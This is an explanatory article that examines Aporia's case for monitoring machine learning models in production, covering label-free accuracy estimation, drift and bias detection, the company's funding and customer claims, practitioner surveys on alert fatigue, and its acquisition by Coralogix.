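Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a model gives each of ten applicants a 90% chance of repaying, and its probabilities are reliable, predicting that all ten will repay should be right for about nine of them. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, developed a version called PAPE that adapts to changes in the inputs. Three of the four authors worked at NannyML, which sells monitoring. In slides for the same paper, Kivimäki (2025) reported that, across more than 900 combinations of census data and models, PAPE gave the best estimates of all the methods tested. That ranking may not hold elsewhere. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that a plain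 average of the model's confidence often beat more complex estimators, and that the best choice depended heavily on the case.

In the loan example, this kind of estimate is much more useful than the stability index. If the model's probabilities are reliable for both groups, the estimate correctly falls to 82.5% when more self-employed people apply, and stays at 92.5% when the shift does no harm. But if accuracy on salaried applicants drops to 80% while the applicants stay the same, the estimate remains at 92.5% although true accuracy is 79%. Kivimäki acknowledges in the slides that PAPE offers no guarantee when P(Y|X) changes. Better mathematics cannot fix this, because the inputs and predictions are identical before and after the change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from American Express, proposes a way to detect concept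 drift without outcomes. Any such method can work only if the change shows up in the inputs or predictions.

The cause of a shift matters even when the shift is visible in the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, or because a faulty database join records no activity for half of them. A standard estimator, which reweights old cases to resemble new ones, missed the true F1 score by 0.01 when people listened less and by 0.16 when the join failed. In the second case, assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error of 0.09.

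Leest and colleagues' method reproduces both kinds of change on old data with known outcomes. On real loan records with simulated missing values, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 when assuming no change. Assuming no change gave slightly better estimates of F1. In a twelve-week trial on the music data, the method showed that a failed join affecting many subscribers did little damage, which could save engineers an urgent repair. But it missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, when the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled. The researchers created the faults themselves and, in their main tests, assumed that engineers had already identified them, so a company with an unexplained alert would have a harder job.

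### Bias and segments

Hason told VentureBeat that Aporia's software would help with bias and fairness as well as performance. Both depend on splitting results by segment. In the post on Coralogix's site, he imagines a property company whose model predicts house prices well in a few neighborhoods and badly in many others. If 80% of sales are in areas where the average error is 5%, and the rest are in areas where it is 25%, the average error across all sales is 9%, which hides the poor predictions in the second group. The company can find the gap once it has the sale prices, although measuring it in an area with three sales a month will take a long time. This example doesn't require drift, since the model may have been poor in those areas from the start.

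In its interview with TechRound, Aporia cited Amazon's recruiting model as a case of unintentional bias against women. The original Reuters report, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), describes an "experimental" tool that gave job candidates one to five stars. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the models had learned from CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon knew that the tool did not treat men and women equally for technical jobs. The tool also returned results "almost at random", according to Arab News (2018), which carried the Reuters story.

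Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, according to the people who spoke to Reuters. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The tool is therefore a weak example of a production model doing harm unnoticed. Amazon also found the bias while the tool was still an experiment, so the case supports testing a model before release at least as much as monitoring it afterwards.

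The case also shows that drift monitoring can miss bias learned from training data. The bias is present from the first day, so comparing production data with the training data may not reveal it. Suppose a hiring model recommends 30% of men and 10% of women in the training data and still does so after release. If the candidates stay similar, the stability index is 0 for every feature and for the predictions. Comparing women with men directly would reveal the difference at once, and Aporia's product let users set one segment as the baseline for another.

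Such a comparison shows unequal treatment but not whether the model is less accurate for women, because the employer never learns how rejected candidates would have performed. It also requires the company to know each person's group. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that banks usually may not use race or gender in a credit model. A bank that doesn't record them for another purpose can't compare its results by group.

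## How investors, customers and practitioners responded

Aporia raised $5 million in April 2021 and $25 million in February 2022. Most press coverage of Hason's argument appeared around the two funding announcements, so it comes largely from the company and its investors. Independent views come mainly from studies of engineers who run models, and few of those studies name Aporia or any other product.

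### The investors' reasons

Vertex Ventures and TLV Partners led Aporia's first funding round. In CTech's *Aporia comes out of stealth, announces $5 million funding to ensure AI integrity*, Emanuel Timor of Vertex said that Aporia was "filling a critical gap in production readiness of AI". Rona Segev of TLV Partners said that companies already monitor their ordinary software and that "it's past time for machine learning to be monitored at the same level". Segev also cited the team's experience in production engineering, which involves keeping software running reliably once people depend on it.

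Hason had worked for Vertex, so the firm's investment is better evidence that it trusted him than that it had independently judged how often models fail.

Tiger Global, a large venture investor, led the second round. Samsung Next joined, and both earlier investors invested again. In the company's press release, which BigDATAwire published as *Aporia Raises $25M to Ensure Responsible AI* (2022), Tiger's John Curtius praised Aporia's "unbelievable growth" and said that the risks of AI keep executives awake at night. According to CTech's *Aporia raises $25 million Series A to make AI ethical and responsible*, Tiger had put $150 million into another Israeli company the day before.

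None of these investors gave figures on model failures, but they and others evidently expected companies to pay for monitoring. Arthur, a rival that launched in 2019, raised $42 million in a single round. Its co-founder Adam Wenchel told TechCrunch that the round was the largest ever for a machine learning monitoring start-up.

### From monitoring to responsible AI

In April 2021 Hason told VentureBeat that the product had three pillars: a way to explore production data, monitoring, and a toolbox for finding the causes of problems. He called monitoring "the beating heart of the system". He was already using the phrase "responsible AI", but bias and fairness were only two of the things customers could monitor.

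By its second funding round, Aporia's product had four pillars, which Hason listed in Jewish Business News' *Aporia Raises $25 Million for Ethical AI* as dashboards, explainability, monitoring and automation. He said that explainability and automation were new. The explainability feature showed how much each input contributed to a prediction and how changing the inputs would change the prediction. The company gave the example of lenders, which may have to tell applicants why they were refused.

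Explanations can also help engineers find a fault. In the missing-income example, an explanation would show that an income of 0 lowered an applicant's score, and an engineer might then ask why so many applicants had no income. But someone would first have to look at one of those applicants, and the explanation could not show whether the 0 was correct.

Aporia's marketing changed more than its product. The 2022 press release put responsible AI in its headline and cited Zillow's losses and a biased recruitment tool. In a later interview, CTech's *Quickfire round*, Hason presented Aporia as "the practical guardrail" for companies that would have to comply with AI regulation. This promised much more than alerts about changed data. Software can measure how differently a model treats two groups, but people still have to decide which differences are unfair or illegal.

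Aporia's rivals also broadened their pitches, some of them earlier. *Explainable Monitoring for Successful Impact with AI Deployments* (Sethuraman, 2021) had already combined monitoring with explanation on behalf of Fiddler. Arthur added explainability and tools against bias.

### Customers and usage claims

VentureBeat reported that Aporia launched with roughly a dozen users across more than 11 "multi-billion-dollar" companies. That is about one user per company, which sounds more like trials than wide adoption.

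In a February 2022 press release, Aporia claimed that its customer base had grown by 600% in six months. It gave no starting number, so the increase could have been from 5 to 35 or from 50 to 350. It also claimed "hundreds of leading companies" as users when it had 20 employees. That is possible if Aporia counted everyone who had signed up for its self-serve product, but it did not explain the figure.

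The release named New Relic, Lemonade and Armis as customers. The founders of Armis had also invested in Aporia's first round, according to *Aporia allows data scientists to quickly create their own custom monitors*. New Relic sells software monitoring, and its guide *Aporia integration* explains how to connect Aporia's alerts to New Relic's product. Lemonade, an insurer, had no obvious tie to Aporia beyond being a customer. It was still on the customer list in December 2024, alongside DoorDash, Munich Re, Bosch and Sixt.

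None of the funding or acquisition announcements quotes a customer, but Hason told CTech a second lending story in 2022. He said a loan model had refused applicants because a data provider was unavailable and their credit history was missing. This may be a separate incident or another version of the changed-schema case.

Users rated Aporia's software 4.8 out of 5 on average, according to AWS's *Aporia ML Observability Platform*, a page in Amazon's online software marketplace. All 67 ratings come from the review site G2. The page's five written reviews date from October 2025 to May 2026, after Aporia's sale. The reviewers like the alerts and the range of features, but three complain about setting the product up. None describes a specific fault that the software caught.

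One outside analyst, Andy Thurai of Constellation Research, commented on the second funding round. He told SiliconANGLE that tools for monitoring servers and networks can't really look into AI models, and that a model can lose accuracy within days or months. He supported the case for products that monitor AI models but did not report any test of Aporia's.

No published criticism appears to name Hason or Aporia. The coverage is mostly funding news and friendly interviews, such as the one in TechRound, so the absence probably reflects a lack of scrutiny.

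### An idea with many authors

Rabanser and colleagues had described silent failure in 2018, and a Stanford course covered it in 2022, so the general argument did not originate with Hason. His example of a changed default value also closely matches one that Shankar, Garcia and colleagues give in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). They credit earlier work at Google with the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and illustrate it with a default that changes from 0 to -1.

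Competitors made much the same case as Hason. According to TheSequence's *Edge#145*, Arize offered to analyze changes in predictions before the ground truth arrived and to trace their causes. In SE Radio's *Andy Dang on AI / ML Observability*, Dang, the head of engineering at WhyLabs, like Hason, explained why Prometheus and Grafana were not enough. Dang also said that a WhyLabs survey of practitioners had attributed 70% of production failures to data, but did not say how many people it covered.

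Dang told a story very like Hason's. A customer had trained a model on five-digit zip codes, and an outside provider began to return longer codes with a hyphen. The customer noticed because it was monitoring the distribution of its inputs. Dang's story is more useful than Hason's because it includes what changed and shows that a simple check for exactly five digits would have caught it. Dang was also franker about the limits of drift detection, calling it "really hard to detect live drift fast" because a company must first collect enough data.

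Hason's own contribution was to let each team write its own monitoring rules in Aporia. CTech reported the company's claim that Aporia was the first customizable platform of this kind to run on both public and private clouds. Customization is useful because a student lender, unlike a mortgage lender, expects many applicants without an income. It did not set Aporia apart for long, if it ever did, since Superwise advertises more than 100 "fully customizable" metrics.

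He also wanted to bring the habits of production engineering to machine learning. Aporia's software, for example, ran asynchronously, checking predictions separately without slowing the model down. But this meant a lender could act on a bad score before the software examined it.

### Engineers and false alarms

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). The engineers ran production models in fields such as banking, advertising and self-driving cars. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, when Aporia was looking for customers. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online groups, so the results describe common experiences but can't establish how widespread they are.

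Much of what the engineers said supports Hason. One, who worked on self-driving cars, said that machine learning bugs "just silently cause errors". In one example the engineer gave, somebody had reversed the labels in the training data, and a colleague happened to notice while reading the code. Several others complained that ground truth arrived late. An engineer in finance waited at least two weeks for outcomes and said that "nobody is solving the label lag problem". Missing or corrupted data had sharply reduced the performance of several engineers' models.

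The engineers worried much less about gradual drift because they retrained their models often, in one team's case every day. One engineer, asked for an example of a problem caused by natural drift, could not think of any. This weakens the case for drift monitoring where outcomes arrive quickly, but a lender that waits six months to learn who defaulted cannot solve the problem by retraining every day.

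Practitioners complained most often about false alarms from monitoring. Many teams set alerts on every input and prediction, and with enough alerts some will go off by chance. If a lender monitors 100 independent quantities, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Engineers who receive too many alerts stop reading them or switch them off, and may then miss a real fault. One engineer who worked on recommendations said, "You typically ignore most alerts", and could recall only one critical alert in years.

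Two engineers had used outside data-monitoring services, which the study does not name, and said that the alerts had not prevented failures. The one in finance found the measurements helpful mainly for explaining a drop in performance afterwards. Basic checks for missing values and impossible numbers were more popular. Another engineer said that the software was the easy part of subtler checks, but that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the limits that trigger an alert.

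That weakens Segev's comparison with ordinary software, where an engineer can often say in advance how slow a response is too slow. It also limits the value of Aporia's customizable monitors, because a team still has to know which rules to write. The 2024 version of the study also reports alert fatigue, but it uses the same 18 interviews, so it is not separate confirmation.

Later surveys reached more people. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024) found that many production models had no monitoring and that practitioners had to build their own tools. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), which probably draws on the same survey, reports that respondents monitored an average of about 39% of their deployed projects. About a third monitored less than 20%, while almost a fifth monitored at least 80%. Hason was therefore right that many companies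 did without monitoring, though the figures don't measure how many were harmed as a result.

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, more than a third of them in Pakistan. Seventy percent had encountered problems in live systems, including declining model performance. Respondents often used Prometheus and Grafana, the general tools that Hason considered too limited. They also reported difficult set-up, extra work and alert fatigue, and some still monitored by hand because they had found no suitable product. Naveed and colleagues also summarize an earlier interview study in which practitioners worried about privacy when they gave their data to outside monitoring tools.

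Few people have tested whether monitoring products work. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a method or tool. Forty-five of those 78 contained no formal evaluation, 24 contained only offline or controlled tests, and nine reported an evaluation in live production.

### What became of the product

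From 2023 Aporia turned increasingly to generative AI, and by 2024 it was selling "guardrails" that check a chatbot's answers in real time. Coralogix announced on 23 December 2024 that it had bought the company. CTech's *Coralogix acquires Aporia in $50M deal to boost AI system transparency* estimated the price at $50 million in cash and Coralogix shares, a modest return on the roughly $30 million that investors had put in. It was also far below the billion-dollar value that Forbes had predicted for Aporia in 2022, according to a company post listed by Plushcap. The price is weak evidence against Hason's argument, because companies can accept the need for monitoring and still build their own tools.

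Hason and Gubkin stayed on to lead a new research center at Coralogix. In its announcement, Coralogix (2024) still mentioned "classic machine learning" and promised to detect drift. *Coralogix Launches AI Center for Cross-Stack Observability* (Smith, 2025) reported the resulting product's launch the following March. The product's 2026 documentation, Coralogix's *AI observability and guardrails*, covers applications built on large language models and AI coding tools but does not mention drift in conventional models.

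Coralogix does not seem to have formally withdrawn the older product, which monitors conventional models. It is not on the company's list of *End-of-Life announcements*, and in May 2026 AWS still listed it at $25,000 a year for uses that included credit risk and demand forecasting. But a user who monitored models with it daily wrote in October 2025 that access now required a full, more expensive Coralogix subscription, so new customers may not have been able to buy it separately.
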